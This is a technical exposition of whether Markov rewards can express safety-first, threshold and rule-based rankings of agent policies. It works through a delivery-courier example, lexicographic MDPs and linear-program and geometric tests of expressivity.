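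The axiom compares risky lotteries only with safe ones, and independence extends it to pairs of risky lotteries. Suppose one plan has a 1% chance of an accident and otherwise leaves the courier idle, while another has a 2% chance and otherwise ends in a delivery. By independence, we can remove the 1% chance of an accident that both plans share and compare what remains. The first plan becomes a certain idle day, and the second becomes a 1/99 chance of an accident and a 98/99 chance of a delivery. Since only the first remainder is safe, the first plan ranks higher. If the two accident probabilities are equal, removing the accidents leaves $p$ and $q$ themselves.

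Herzberg (2009), in *Elementary non-Archimedean utility theory*, proves the mirror image of this lemma, in which any chance of one outcome is better than every lottery without it. Herzberg's examples are Pascal's wager, where the outcome is salvation, and a war that justifies risking nearly everything to win.

From the lemma, Shakerinava and colleagues derive a utility with two entries:

$$u(o) = \begin{cases} (0,\ u'(o)) & \text{if } o \text{ is safe},\\ (-1,\ 0) & \text{if } o \text{ is as bad as } o^\dagger. \end{cases}$$

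The function $u'$ is an ordinary utility for safe outcomes, which exists because continuity holds among them. Averaging gives $u([\alpha,p]) = (\alpha - 1,\ \alpha\,u'(p))$. The first entry is minus the probability of an accident. The courier's policies, from best to worst, are:

| Policy | Two-part utility |
|---|---:|
| Always take the detour | (0, 6) |
| Always stay put | (0, 0) |
| Shortcut 1% of the time, otherwise stay put | (−0.001, 0.09) |
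| Shortcut 20% of the time, otherwise detour | (−0.02, 6.6) |
| Always take the shortcut | (−0.1, 9) |

The second entry is the probability of safety multiplied by the expected utility given safety. Shakerinava and colleagues describe it as only the expected utility given safety, but the missing factor can't change a comparison, because the second entry matters only when both options have the same probability of safety. For the same reason, the task value of an accident is arbitrary, and replacing $(-1, 0)$ with $(-1, -100)$ or even $(-1, 50)$ doesn't change the ranking.

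### From outcomes to sequences

To reward an agent step by step, the designer needs a rule for adding an event $e$ to the front of a sequence $\tau$. With memorylessness added to the other assumptions, the rule for an event that doesn't end the run is

$$u(e \cdot \tau) = \begin{pmatrix} 0 \\ r(e) \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ r(e) & \gamma(e) \end{pmatrix} u(\tau).$$

An accident ends the run with utility $(-1, 0)$, and a safe final event has utility $(0, r(e))$. The multiplier $\gamma(e)$ acts as a discount but can be any positive number, including one above 1. Bowling and colleagues found the same in the single-number theory, where memorylessness is equivalent to temporal $\gamma$-indifference without the upper limit of 1 on $\gamma$.

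The matrix takes this form because a sequence has utility $(-1, 0)$ if it contains an accident and $(0, x)$ for some $x$ if it doesn't. Adding a harmless event in front of an accident sequence gives another accident sequence, so the utility must stay at $(-1, 0)$. This requires the top-left entry to be 1 and the bottom-left entry to be $r(e)$, which cancels the points earned on the way to the accident.

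Suppose the courier has two parcels and a discount of 0.9. It delivers the first by the detour and the second by the shortcut. The shortcut alone is worth $(-0.1, 9)$, so the whole plan is worth

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0 \\ 6 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 6 & 0.9 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} -0.1 \\ 9 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} -0.1 \\ 6 - 0.6 + 8.1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} -0.1 \\ 13.5 \end{pmatrix}.$$

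We can check this against the histories. With probability 0.9 both parcels arrive, for $6 + 0.9 \times 10 = 15$ points, and with probability 0.1 the run counts for 0 points, so the average is 13.5. Taking the detour twice is worth $(0, 11.4)$ and ranks higher.

The 0.6 points that the courier loses can change a ranking. If it takes the shortcut first and the detour second, the risk is still 10%, and the second entry is $0.9 \times (10 + 0.9 \times 6) = 13.86$. The recursion ranks this plan above the detour-first plan. An ordinary expected return counts the 6 points that the courier earned before the accident, so the detour-first plan scores 14.1 and the order reverses. The two methods measure safety the same way but differ on what counts as task performance in a run that ends in an accident. A designer who thinks a parcel delivered before a crash still has value should not adopt this recursion,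 because it treats all unsafe runs as equally bad.

### One policy for every starting state

A Markov decision process (MDP) with ordered rewards of this kind is called a lexicographic MDP. Shakerinava and colleagues prove that every finite lexicographic MDP has a stationary, deterministic policy that is optimal from every starting state, if the diagonal entries of every multiplier are below 1. They prove this by solving ordinary MDPs in sequence. They first find the actions in each state that achieve the best possible first entry and delete the others. Every remaining policy is equally good on the first entry, so they can then maximise the second entry as an ordinary reward. In *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse, Hammond and colleagues give learning algorithms for ordered rewards and prove that the algorithms converge.

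A constrained MDP has no such guarantee. In the two-state example from *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*, let $\beta$ be the probability of starting on the left. When $\beta \ge 0.5$, the best stationary policy moves right with probability $(1-\beta)/\beta$. It always moves if $\beta = 0.5$, moves two thirds of the time if $\beta = 0.6$, and never moves if $\beta = 1$. The agent's behavior in the same state therefore depends on how likely it was to start elsewhere, even though it didn't. *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs* (2023) adapts the same kind of example and finds that, except at the two extremes, there is only one optimal stationary policy and it is random.

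If the constrained quantity instead comes first in a lexicographic ordering, the agent never moves, whatever $\beta$ is. This ordering is simple and consistent, but it halves the task score in the earlier case of $\beta = 0.75$.

Some designers can't use random policies, because they must be able to explain and reproduce each decision. Under constraints, even finding out whether an acceptable deterministic policy exists is NP-hard, so no fast general method is known. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* proves this by turning a road map with $N$ towns into a decision problem that gives a reward of 1 for each departure from home. The return equals $1/(1-\gamma^N)$ only if the route visits every town once before coming home. Two constraints can force the return to equal this value, so a fast test for acceptable policies would also solve the Hamiltonian cycle problem, which is NP-hard.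 A designer who ranks rewards lexicographically avoids this difficulty by solving two ordinary MDPs.

The contrast arises because lexicographic preferences satisfy independence and constraints violate it. *Conditions on Preference Relations that Guarantee the Existence of Optimal Policies* (2023) proves, without assuming continuity, that an optimal policy exists if preferences are complete and transitive and satisfy a consistency condition, and that this policy can be deterministic. It also proves that completeness and transitivity alone aren't enough. Shakerinava and colleagues describe the consistency condition as slightly weaker than independence, and say the result applies to trees, where no situation recurs.

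### The safety entry has no discount

The optimality theorem requires diagonal entries below 1, but the top-left entry in the safety recursion is 1. So the theorem, as stated, doesn't cover the paper's model of safety, except in problems like the original courier's, where the first event ends the run.

The theorem does cover lexicographic rewards in which every entry has a discount below 1, but a later accident then counts for less. With a discount of 0.9, a 10% risk today contributes −0.1 to the first entry, while an 11% risk tomorrow contributes −0.099. The agent therefore prefers the larger, later risk, whatever the task rewards. A discount closer to 1 reduces this distortion but doesn't remove it. At 0.99 per step, an accident 100 steps away has only 37% of its full weight.

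The assumption can't be dropped for every ordered reward. Suppose a robot's first priority is to return to base eventually, with no discount, and its second is to earn 1 point for each day in the field, discounted by 0.9. Returning after $n$ days is worth $(1,\ 10(1-0.9^n))$. Staying out one more day always improves the second entry without affecting the first, because the robot can still return later. But staying out forever is worth only $(0, 10)$, so no policy is optimal.

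The theorem's conclusion still holds for the safety model if there are finitely many states and actions and each $\gamma(e)$ is below 1. To prove this, we define $v(s)$ as the lowest probability of an accident that any policy can achieve from state $s$, with $v = 1$ once an accident has happened. In every state, at least one action keeps the average of $v$ over the next states equal to $v(s)$. We delete all other actions.

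1. Under any policy that uses only the remaining actions, the average of $v$ never changes.
2. Since $v$ is 1 after an accident and never negative, the chance of an accident within $T$ steps can't exceed the starting value $v(s)$, however large $T$ is.
3. So every such policy achieves the minimum risk, and the ordinary theorem picks the best of them on the second entry.

Delay does no harm here because a run that goes on forever without an accident is a success. The gap is therefore in the stated assumption, and a designer who wants to minimise the undiscounted probability of an accident is still guaranteed a deterministic policy that is optimal from every starting state. This guarantee doesn't extend to safety goals that require the agent to reach some state eventually.

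### When a tiny difference in risk decides everything

The main objection to strict priority is that a tiny difference in risk overrides any task gain. Suppose one policy has an accident in 1% of runs and earns 9,000 points, while another has one accident fewer in every ten million runs and earns nothing. The safety-first ranking puts the second policy higher. In an environment with many sources of risk, exact ties in safety are rare, so the task entry may hardly ever matter.

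Learning makes the problem worse because the agent has to estimate its risks. After 10,000 runs, an estimated accident rate of 1% has a standard error of about 0.1 percentage points. Detecting a difference of one in ten million would take trillions of runs. With fewer runs, sampling noise in the risk estimates would decide many comparisons, regardless of task performance.

McCarthy and colleagues report a common argument for strict priority. Someone may reasonably prefer the status quo to any gamble between an extra dollar and being tortured to death, however small the chance of torture. But people cross roads to pick up small sums, and crossing a road carries some risk of a terrible death. The torture example supports the claim that strict priority is rationally permissible, but it doesn't show that a designer should want it when every useful action carries some risk.

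A better reply is to use strict priority only where exact ties are common. Shakerinava and colleagues suggest keeping an AI system inside a sandbox, a restricted computing environment, as a possible first entry in the reward. If many policies have no chance of leaving the sandbox, they tie on safety and the agent can choose among them by task performance. The same happens in their path-planning example, where an agent that must reach a target can go around an unsafe region or cut through it. Because some routes carry no risk, lexicographic optimisation finds the shortest of them, as does a constraint with its limit set to zero. If every route carried some risk, the lexicographic agent would take the least risky one, however long it was.

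Where risk is unavoidable, the designer could allow some slack and treat small differences in safety as ties. Doing this for each pair of policies creates a cycle. Let the slack be 5 percentage points, and compare three couriers that take the detour whenever they don't take the shortcut:

| Use of the shortcut | Accident risk | Task points |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0% | 0% | 6 |
| 40% | 4% | 7.2 |
| 80% | 8% | 8.4 |

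The second courier beats the first on points, and the third beats the second, because each pair is within the slack, but the first beats the third on safety. Measuring slack from the safest available policy removes this cycle. The rule then becomes a threshold on risk, and the best courier again flips a coin between the shortcut and the detour.

A threshold ranking can also be written as a list, with $\min(J_{\text{safe}}, c)$ first and the task score second. Blume and colleagues point out that preferences about whether a constraint is met have a lexicographic form in general. But $\min(J_{\text{safe}}, c)$ isn't an average over outcomes, so no list of rewards of any length can produce the ranking over all lotteries.

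Rounding risk into bands, say 0–5% and 5–10%, also avoids cycles but violates independence. A courier with 4% risk and 7.2 points ranks above one with 6% risk and 7.8 points because it is in a lower band. If each courier instead flips a fair coin and takes the detour on heads, their risks fall to 2% and 3%. They are now in the same band, and the second ranks higher, with 6.9 points to the first's 6.6. A designer can make the measure coarser without violating independence by counting only serious injuries as unsafe and counting scratched paint in the task entry. This reduces the number of conflicts, but any difference in the chance of serious injury, however small, still overrides the task entry.

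These repairs have the same problem. Under independence, if a given task gain justifies one extra accident in a million runs, then twice the gain justifies two. The designer has then set an exchange rate between task gain and accidents, which a single reward can express with a finite penalty. A designer who wants to accept small risks for enough gain but refuse large ones whatever the gain has to give up independence, and so loses the guarantee that some deterministic policy is optimal from every starting state.

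## Proofs by counterexample: finite sets of policies in a known environment

Abel and colleagues study the smaller problem of a designer who has only one environment and a finite set of policies to consider. They fix the states, actions, transition probabilities, discount and starting state, consider only deterministic stationary policies, and ask which tasks a Markov reward can express. Finding one task that no Markov reward can express is enough to prove that Markov rewards cannot express every task.

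### Three kinds of task

Abel and colleagues let the designer state a task in three ways:

- A set of acceptable policies, which either tie at the top (the strict version) or only have to beat every unacceptable policy (the looser version).
- A partial ordering of policies. "Partial" means that the designer may leave some pairs unranked, for example by naming a few excellent policies and a few disastrous ones and ignoring the rest.
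- A partial ordering of trajectories of a fixed length. The reward then has to order the returns of individual runs instead of averages over runs.

*On Tasks and Rewards* (2022), a set of lecture slides on this work, includes the task of reaching a goal safely and avoiding lava "at all costs". A Markov reward can express this task when it is treated as an ordering of trajectories. There are finitely many trajectories of a given length, so a large enough penalty for lava ranks every trajectory that touches it below every one that doesn't. The tasks that no Markov reward can express have a different structure.

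### A rule for a room the robot never enters

Suppose a robot works in a workshop next to a vault full of gas. It can weld or sweep, and neither action takes it into the vault. The designer wants it to weld in the workshop but sweep if it is ever in the vault, and accepts no other policy.

No reward function can express this task. A robot that would weld if it were in the vault behaves exactly like the acceptable one, because both weld in the workshop forever. With a discount of 0.9, each has an occupancy of 10 for welding in the workshop and 0 for everything else. Both therefore have an expected return of $10\,R(\text{workshop}, \text{weld})$ under any reward function.

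This is the steady-state type of counterexample, and it is fragile. If the robot had even a one-in-a-million chance of ending up in the vault, the two occupancy measures would differ, and a penalty for welding there would distinguish the policies. Counting some runs that start in the vault would have the same effect.

### Exactly one of two keys

The entailment type of counterexample concerns states that the robot visits repeatedly. A robot walks back and forth between the front and back doors of a depot, starting at the front. At each visit it either locks the door until the next visit or leaves it unlocked. A thief can walk in if both doors are unlocked, and nobody can escape a fire if both are locked, so the safety rule is to lock exactly one of them.

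K stands for turning the key and N for not turning it, and each policy lists the action at the front door first. With a discount factor of 0.9, the robot's discounted visits to the front door total $1 + 0.81 + \dots \approx 5.26$, and those to the back door total about 4.74.

| Policy | Key turns at the front | Key turns at the back | Total | Acceptable |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---|
| KK | 5.26 | 4.74 | 10 | No |
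| KN | 5.26 | 0 | 5.26 | Yes |
| NK | 0 | 4.74 | 4.74 | Yes |
| NN | 0 | 0 | 0 | No |

Let $f_K$ and $f_N$ be the rewards for the two actions at the front door, and $b_K$ and $b_N$ those at the back. The rule requires KN to beat KK and NK to beat NN:

$$5.26 f_K + 4.74 b_N > 5.26 f_K + 4.74 b_K \quad\Rightarrow\quad b_N > b_K,$$

$$5.26 f_N + 4.74 b_K > 5.26 f_N + 4.74 b_N \quad\Rightarrow\quad b_K > b_N.$$

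The two conclusions contradict each other, so no Markov reward expresses the rule. No Markov reward expresses the looser version of the task either, because neither inequality depends on KN and NK being tied.

The requirement "at most one key" is easier to express. A reward of −1 for each turn of a key gives NN, NK, KN and KK expected returns of 0, −4.74, −5.26 and −10, so KK, the only forbidden policy, ranks last. The strict version, which requires the three permitted policies to tie, still cannot be expressed. If NN, NK and KN tie, turning a key makes no difference to the expected return at either door, so KK ties with them.

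Abel and colleagues' original example has two abstract states and requires each of two actions in exactly one of them, a pattern called exclusive or (XOR). They add that no other transition probabilities or discount would help. This follows from the policy improvement theorem, which says that if a deterministic policy isn't optimal from every state, then changing its action in some single state gives a policy that is at least as good from every state. Changing KN's action at one door gives KK or NN, which both must score lower, so KN must already be optimal from both doors. The same is true of NK. Both actions are then optimal at both doors, which makes KK and NN optimal too, so they can't score lower.

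This argument works whenever the only acceptable policies are two that differ in at least two states. In the example that Abel and colleagues use for general readers, a robot must go all the way around a grid, clockwise or counterclockwise. Whether a clockwise step is right depends on which way the robot was already going, and a Markov reward can't depend on that.

If the agent in a finite environment has a choice of actions in at least two states, there is an acceptable set that no Markov reward expresses. Abel and Ho state this for every finite environment, but it isn't true of the original courier. The courier makes a single decision, so a reward of 0 for acceptable actions and −1 for the others expresses any acceptable set.

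The same contradiction arises for trajectories if a run consists of one visit to each door, with weight 1 on the front-door reward and 0.9 on the back-door reward. A history-based reward avoids it by giving one point at the end of a run in which the robot turned exactly one key.

### A linear program that decides the question

For any task on such a list, a computer can find a suitable reward or prove that none exists. Treat the reward function as a list of unknown numbers, one for each state and action. The expected return of a policy is the dot product $R \cdot m_\pi$, and the designer can calculate $m_\pi$ beforehand because the environment is known. Each required preference for $\pi$ over $\pi'$ becomes a linear inequality,

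$$R \cdot m_\pi \ \ge\ R \cdot m_{\pi'} + \varepsilon,$$

and each required tie becomes an equation. Maximising a linear quantity under such conditions is a linear program, for which fast methods exist.

Without the margin $\varepsilon$, a reward of zero everywhere would satisfy every inequality. The program maximizes this margin. If the maximum is positive, the resulting reward expresses the task, and if it is zero, no reward does. Doubling every reward also doubles the margin, so the program needs a cap on reward size, which the published pseudocode leaves out. Alternatively, the designer can set $\varepsilon = 1$ and check whether any solution exists.

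For the courier, keep the task rewards and let only the reward for an accident, $y$, be unknown. The detour already beats staying put, so the safety-first ranking of the three deterministic policies needs only one more condition, that staying put beat the shortcut. With $\varepsilon = 1$, this is

$$0 \ \ge\ 0.9 \times 10 + 0.1\,y + 1, \qquad \text{that is,} \qquad y \le -100.$$

Every safety-first ranking of finitely many policies passes this test if the safety and task scores are both expected returns of Markov rewards with the same discount. Let $\delta$ be the smallest non-zero difference in safety score between any two of the policies, and $D$ the largest difference in task score. Add $M$ times the safety reward to the task reward, with $M > D/\delta$. A safer policy then ranks higher because it gains at least $M\delta$ from safety and loses at most $D$ on the task. Equally safe policies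 keep their task order. Strict priority for safety therefore doesn't explain why the key rule is inexpressible. The argument requires a smallest non-zero difference $\delta$, which may not exist for an infinite set of stochastic policies.

When the task is a set of acceptable policies, the program can leave out most of the unacceptable ones. Abel, Dabney and colleagues prove in their *Appendix* that the program only has to compare the acceptable policies with the "fringe", the unacceptable policies that differ from an acceptable one in a single state. Suppose every acceptable policy scores higher than every fringe policy. From any policy, a path of one-state improvements leads to an optimal policy without lowering the score. A path that starts at an acceptable policy can't leave the set, because it would have to enter the fringe, where scores are lower, so the optimal policy it reaches is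 acceptable. A path from an unacceptable policy to that optimum must pass through the fringe, so the unacceptable policy scores no higher than some fringe policy, and therefore lower than every acceptable one.

The proof bounds the number of fringe policies for each acceptable policy by $|A|$, the number of actions. This bound is too low. With four states and three actions, for example, eight policies differ from a given policy in exactly one state. The correct bound is $|S|(|A|-1)$, where $|S|$ is the number of states, and the method is still fast.

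"Fast" here means relative to the length of the designer's list. An environment with 20 states and four actions has over a trillion deterministic policies, so nobody could write a full ranking of them. The speed also depends on allowing rewards to be any number. Abel and colleagues prove that deciding whether a policy ordering is expressible is NP-hard if each reward has to be 0 or 1. Their proof translates a logic puzzle into required preferences, with a reward of 1 standing for "true". For example, "at least one of these three statements is true" becomes the requirement that an equal chance of ending in each of three final states be preferred to a guaranteed reward of 0.

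Abel and colleagues measured how often tasks fail by running the program on random acceptable sets, mostly in environments with four states and three actions, using 200 sets per setting. In nearly every setting, some sets were inexpressible. The looser version succeeded more often than the strict one, and the share of successes fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. The argument about policies that differ in two states explains this decline. With four states and three actions, only eight of the 80 alternatives to any policy differ from it in a single state, so at most 10% of randomly chosen pairs are expressible. A designer's safety rules aren't random sets, so these rates don't indicate how often real rules fail.

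They also tried a designed reward in the grid world with a goal and a fire, where the agent slips sideways 35% of the time. The two acceptable policies were extremely cautious. Under both, an agent beside the fire chose a safe direction and relied on slips to make progress. With the designed reward, a standard learning algorithm quickly found one of these policies. With the usual reward of +1 for the goal and −1 for the fire, the algorithm tended to settle on slightly different behaviour. The comparison gives the designed reward an advantage, because the designer had to know the cautious policies to compute it.

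### Separating good policies from bad with a plane

In geometric terms, each policy in the linear program is a point whose coordinates are the entries of its occupancy measure. A reward function is a direction in the same space, and expected return measures how far a point lies in that direction. All points with the same expected return form a plane perpendicular to that direction.

Expressing an acceptable set in the looser sense therefore means finding a plane that separates the good policies from the bad ones. Such a plane exists if and only if no mixture of good policies coincides with a mixture of bad ones, a standard result that Miura applies to rewards.

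1. Suppose two such mixtures coincide. They have the same expected return under every reward. But if every good policy beat every bad one, the mixture of good policies would have the higher return. So no reward works.
2. Suppose no two such mixtures coincide. The mixtures of good policies and the mixtures of bad policies then form two solid shapes that don't touch. Take the closest pair of points, one from each shape, and let the reward be the direction from the bad point to the good one. A plane halfway between them, at right angles to that direction, separates the shapes.

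In the key example, only the two columns of key turns matter, and the four policies are the corners of a rectangle. The good policies, KN and NK, are at opposite corners, and so are the bad ones. Both pairs have the same midpoint, (2.63, 2.37), so an even mixture of the good policies gives the same point as an even mixture of the bad ones. For "at most one key", three corners are good, and a line can separate them from the fourth. The strict version would require all three good corners to lie on one line, which is impossible in a rectangle.

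The same test works for orderings. A list of strict preferences is inexpressible if and only if the preferences can be weighted so that the mixture of the preferred policies equals the mixture of the rejected ones. Anyone can check the weights by hand, even if a computer found them.

The crossing diagonals also show that a Markov reward does not capture which actions occur together. Suppose a coin toss at the start chooses between KN and NK, or between KK and NN. Either way, the robot turns each key half the time. In the first case exactly one door is locked every time, while in the second both doors are locked or neither is. The occupancy measure is the same in both cases because it records only how often the robot takes each action.

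### Which assumption each counterexample breaks

Bowling and colleagues trace the two counterexamples to different requirements of their theory. In the workshop, the two policies produce the same histories at every length, so the theory's rule for comparing policies must rank them equally. A task that distinguishes between them therefore doesn't count as a goal.

Designers do care what a robot would do in an emergency that they never expect. But a designer who worries about the vault doesn't fully believe that the robot can't get in. The designer can make the task expressible by giving that event a small probability in the model.

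The key rule counts as a goal, but it violates temporal $\gamma$-indifference, the fifth axiom of the Markov Reward Theorem. Under that axiom, putting the same step in front of two continuations may shrink the preference between them but can't reverse it. After the robot turns the front key, leaving the back door unlocked is better than turning the back key, so the axiom requires leaving it unlocked to be better on its own. After the robot leaves the front door unlocked, turning the back key is better, so the axiom also requires the opposite. Bowling and colleagues consider only one of these first steps in their printed argument, which isn't enough for a contradiction, but adding the other completes the argument.

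Miura suggests that such tasks violate independence instead. This is true if the outcomes are single steps, because the two coin tosses above produce the same steps equally often but the designer prefers one toss to the other. If the outcomes are whole histories, the tosses produce different lotteries, and independence holds. The key rule is a consistent preference that the reward can't express because the state doesn't record what happened at the other door. In *Expressing Non-Markov Reward to a Markov Agent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2022) resolve the problem by adding to the state. So a negative answer from the linear program can be a sign that the states record too little, as Abel, Dabney and colleagues suggest in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward (Extended Abstract)*.

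### Several rewards with limits

"Exactly one key" means "at least one" and "at most one", and a separate reward can enforce each condition. Miura gives the agent several Markov rewards, sets a lower limit for each, and accepts a policy if every expected return reaches its limit. In the key example, the first reward is +1 for each turn of a key, with a limit of 2, and the second is −1, with a limit of −8. Together they require a discounted total between 2 and 8 key turns. KN (5.26) and NK (4.74) pass, while KK (10) and NN (0) fail.

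Each limit adds a plane, and together the planes bound the acceptable region. Miura proves that some number of rewards works if and only if no bad policy has the same occupancy measure as a mixture of good ones. The designer can then separate each bad policy from the good ones with its own plane, so the number of rewards needed never exceeds the number of bad policies, though one plane often excludes many of them. Deterministic policies meet the condition as long as no good policy has the same occupancy measure as a bad one, because the occupancy measure of a deterministic policy is a corner of the region of possible occupancy measures, and a corner is never a mixture of other points.

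This guarantee can fail for random policies. Suppose the robot tosses a coin at every visit to decide whether to turn the key. On half of its rounds the doors are both locked or both unlocked, but its discounted total is 5, which is within Miura's limits. Adding more rewards wouldn't exclude this policy, because its occupancy measure is the even mixture of those of KN and NK, so it satisfies any limits that both of those policies satisfy.

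Miura's construction also only separates acceptable policies from unacceptable ones, so it gives the agent nothing to maximise. Bowling and colleagues note that the extra expressive power requires giving up at least one of their axioms.

### More than one environment

All these answers depend on occupancy measures, which the designer can calculate only for a known environment. If there are several known environments, the program includes the inequalities from all of them, and these may contradict one another.

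In Abel and colleagues' proof of this, the agent starts in one of two rooms with equal probability and can then press a red or a blue button. The acceptable policies press red in room 1 and blue in room 2. In one environment, red keeps the agent where it is and blue moves it to the other room, so the acceptable policies end up in room 1 and stay there. In the other environment, the buttons have the opposite effects, and the same policies end up in room 2. A reward that depends only on the room would have to be higher for room 1 in the first environment and for room 2 in the second.

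This proof doesn't cover rewards that also depend on the action. A reward of one point for pressing red in room 1 or blue in room 2 expresses the task in both environments. Abel and colleagues suspect that there are other examples such rewards can't express, and one is easy to construct for policy orderings. Suppose a robot patrols three doors on a fixed schedule. The designer ranks locking only the front door above locking only the back, and locking only the back above locking only the side, but ranks locking both the back and the side above locking only the front. Let $f$, $b$ and $c$ be the bonuses for locking the front, back and side doors.

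- If the robot visits all three equally often, the ranking requires $f > b > c$ and $b + c > f$. Bonuses of 4, 3 and 2 work.
- If it visits the front four times as often as each of the others, the ranking requires $4f > b > c$ and $b + c > 4f$. Bonuses of 1, 3 and 2 work.

No bonuses work for both schedules, because the first requires $b + c$ to be less than $2f$ and the second requires more than $4f$. A designer who doesn't know the schedule can't use the linear program to choose the bonuses, because the visit frequencies are inputs to the program.

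## Proofs by counterexample: rankings of every policy

For any finite list of policies, a penalty reproduces the safety-first ranking if it is large enough for the smallest difference in safety between them. If a courier may randomise, there is no smallest difference, because it can take the shortcut once in a hundred trips, once in a million or once in a billion. No fixed penalty is large enough for all of these policies, and Skalse and Abate prove that no other reward function reproduces the ranking either.

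### One reward can only weigh the scores

Suppose a designer has several Markov rewards $R_1, \dots, R_k$ with the same discount, in one known environment. Each policy then has $k$ expected returns, $J_1, \dots, J_k$. The designer ranks all policies by some rule that uses these scores, such as "safety first" or "highest worst score". Skalse and Abate's theorem is that if any single Markov reward reproduces the ranking, then so does a weighted sum

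$$R = w_1 R_1 + \dots + w_k R_k.$$

The designer therefore never has to look beyond weighted sums. If no choice of weights works, no Markov reward does.

The proof uses the fact that expected return is linear in the occupancy measure. Let $R$ be a reward that reproduces the ranking.

1. The rule depends only on the scores. Two policies with identical scores tie, so $R$ must give them the same expected return.
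2. Take a policy that gives every action some probability in every state. Its occupancy measure $x$ lies in the interior of the region of possible occupancy measures. A small enough step from $x$, in any direction in which the region extends, leads to the occupancy measure of another policy.
3. Suppose a step $v$ changes none of the scores, so that $R_i \cdot v = 0$ for every $i$. By step 1, the policies before and after the step tie, so $R \cdot v = 0$ as well.
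4. The return under $R$ thus stays constant whenever all the scores do. By a standard result in linear algebra, it must be a weighted sum of the scores, plus a constant that doesn't affect the ranking.

For example, suppose the courier can whistle on its way, which changes neither its safety nor its points. A reward with a bonus for whistling would score a whistling courier above an otherwise identical silent one. The ranking ties the two, so this reward can't reproduce it.

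The published proof is slightly imprecise in two places. Its definition of a rule allows policies with identical scores to rank differently, but step 1 excludes this. It also describes the region of occupancy measures as open, meaning without boundary points, although deterministic policies are its corners. Starting from an interior point fixes the second problem, and neither affects the results on safety.

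The economist John Harsanyi published a similar theorem in 1955. It concerns a group in which each member, and the group as a whole, has a utility function over a finite set of outcomes. If the group is indifferent between two lotteries whenever all its members are, then its utility is a weighted sum of theirs. In Skalse and Abate's version, histories replace outcomes, the separate rewards replace the members, and the single reward replaces the group. Harsanyi's theorem doesn't cover this case directly, because there may be infinitely many histories and the only lotteries available are those that some policy can produce. If there were very few, perhaps no two would have the same scores, and the indifference condition would exclude nothing. Step 2 deals with this by showing that a fully random policy always has enough neighbours.

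### Why no weights put safety first

With one safety reward and one task reward, the weighted sum is $w_s J_{\text{safe}} + w_t J_{\text{task}}$. Suppose small changes to some policy can change $J_{\text{safe}}$ and $J_{\text{task}}$ by any combination of small amounts.

- If $w_t = 0$, equally safe policies tie, however much their task scores differ. The safety-first ranking separates them.
- If $w_t \neq 0$, change the policy so that its safety score moves by $w_t\varepsilon$ and its task score by $-w_s\varepsilon$, for some small $\varepsilon$. The sum changes by $w_s w_t \varepsilon - w_t w_s \varepsilon = 0$. Two policies that differ in safety now tie, which never happens in a safety-first ranking.

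So no weights work, and by the theorem no Markov reward does.

Skalse and Abate list three kinds of exception, and closing one of the courier's options gives an example of each. A reward is trivial if all policies have the same expected return under it. Without the shortcut, every policy is equally safe, so the safety reward is trivial and the task reward gives the full ranking. Two rewards are opposite if they rank all policies in reverse order. Without the detour, the courier can earn points only by taking risks, and a reward of −1 for each use of the shortcut gives the full ranking. Two rewards are equivalent if they rank all policies the same way. This happens if the courier can't stay put and every delivery earns 10 points, because it then loses points only through accidents. The priority of safety never overrides the task in the first and third cases, but always does in the second.

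Skalse and Abate's own proof instead uses a result from an earlier paper. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022) calls a pair of rewards hackable if some change of policy raises one's expected return and lowers the other's. It proves that two non-trivial, unhackable rewards must be equivalent if the set of policies includes some policy together with all its small variations. A reward that reproduces the safety-first ranking never gives a less safe policy a higher expected return, so it and the safety reward are unhackable and must be equivalent. This is a contradiction, because the safety reward ties equally safe policies that the ranking separates by task score.

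This version implies that the designer can't avoid the problem by restricting the agent to a narrow range of behaviour. Suppose the courier must take the shortcut between 1% and 2% of the time and can divide the rest freely between the detour and the depot. Every reward still ranks some of the courier's policies in the wrong order or ties some that should be ranked differently.

### The courier with a penalty

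For the courier, the result takes only a few lines. Under any Markov reward, a courier that takes the shortcut with probability $p$ and the detour with probability $d$ has an expected return of the form

$$J(p, d) = c + a\,p + b\,d.$$

Among riskless couriers, those that take more detours must score higher, so $b$ must be positive. But a courier that takes the shortcut with probability $p$ and the detour otherwise must score below one that stays put, however small $p$ is. This requires $a\,p + b\,(1-p) < 0$. As $p$ approaches 0, the left side approaches $b$, so $b$ can't be positive.

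Now keep the task points and subtract a penalty $C$ for an accident. The courier that takes the shortcut with probability $p$ and the detour otherwise has an expected return of

$$9p + 6(1-p) - 0.1\,C\,p = 6 - (0.1\,C - 3)\,p.$$

If $C$ is above 30, the best choice is $p = 0$, so the agent that maximises this reward always takes the detour. Staying put earns 0. The risky courier still scores higher than that whenever

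$$p < \frac{6}{0.1\,C - 3}.$$

| Penalty $C$ | Risky courier beats staying put if it takes the shortcut less than | Accident risk at that point |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 100 | 85.7% of the time | 8.6% |
| 1,000 | 6.2% | 0.62% |
| 10,000 | 0.60% | 0.060% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0060% | 0.00060% |

Raising the penalty shrinks the range of misranked couriers but never removes it.

The last column also gives the largest difference in accident risk between any two couriers that the reward ranks in the wrong order. With $C = 1{,}000$, the safer of two couriers always scores higher if their risks differ by more than 0.62 percentage points. In general, if task scores differ by at most $D$, a penalty of $C$ correctly orders every pair whose risks differ by more than $D/C$.

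Of the two half-trained couriers from the first section, the riskier one earns 6.51 more task points but carries 1.9 percentage points more risk, so it scores higher until the penalty reaches about 343.

An infinite penalty would rank every riskless courier above every risky one. But all the risky couriers would tie at minus infinity, whether their risk was 10% or one in a million. An agent that began with risky behaviour would gain nothing by becoming safer unless it eliminated the risk completely.

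### Rankings with a limit on risk

Skalse and Abate prove a matching result for threshold rankings. In their version, policies that break the limit are ranked by safety alone. Under a limit of 5%, any two couriers that take the shortcut 60% of the time therefore tie, even if one spends the rest of its time on detours and the other stays at the depot. To tie them, a reward must give a detour the same value as staying at the depot, so $b = 0$. But among couriers that meet the limit, more detours must score higher, so $b$ must be positive.

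Ranking the unsafe policies differently wouldn't help. Among policies that meet the limit, only the task score counts, so the reward must be equivalent to the task reward. Always taking the shortcut, which breaks the limit, then outscores staying put, which meets it.

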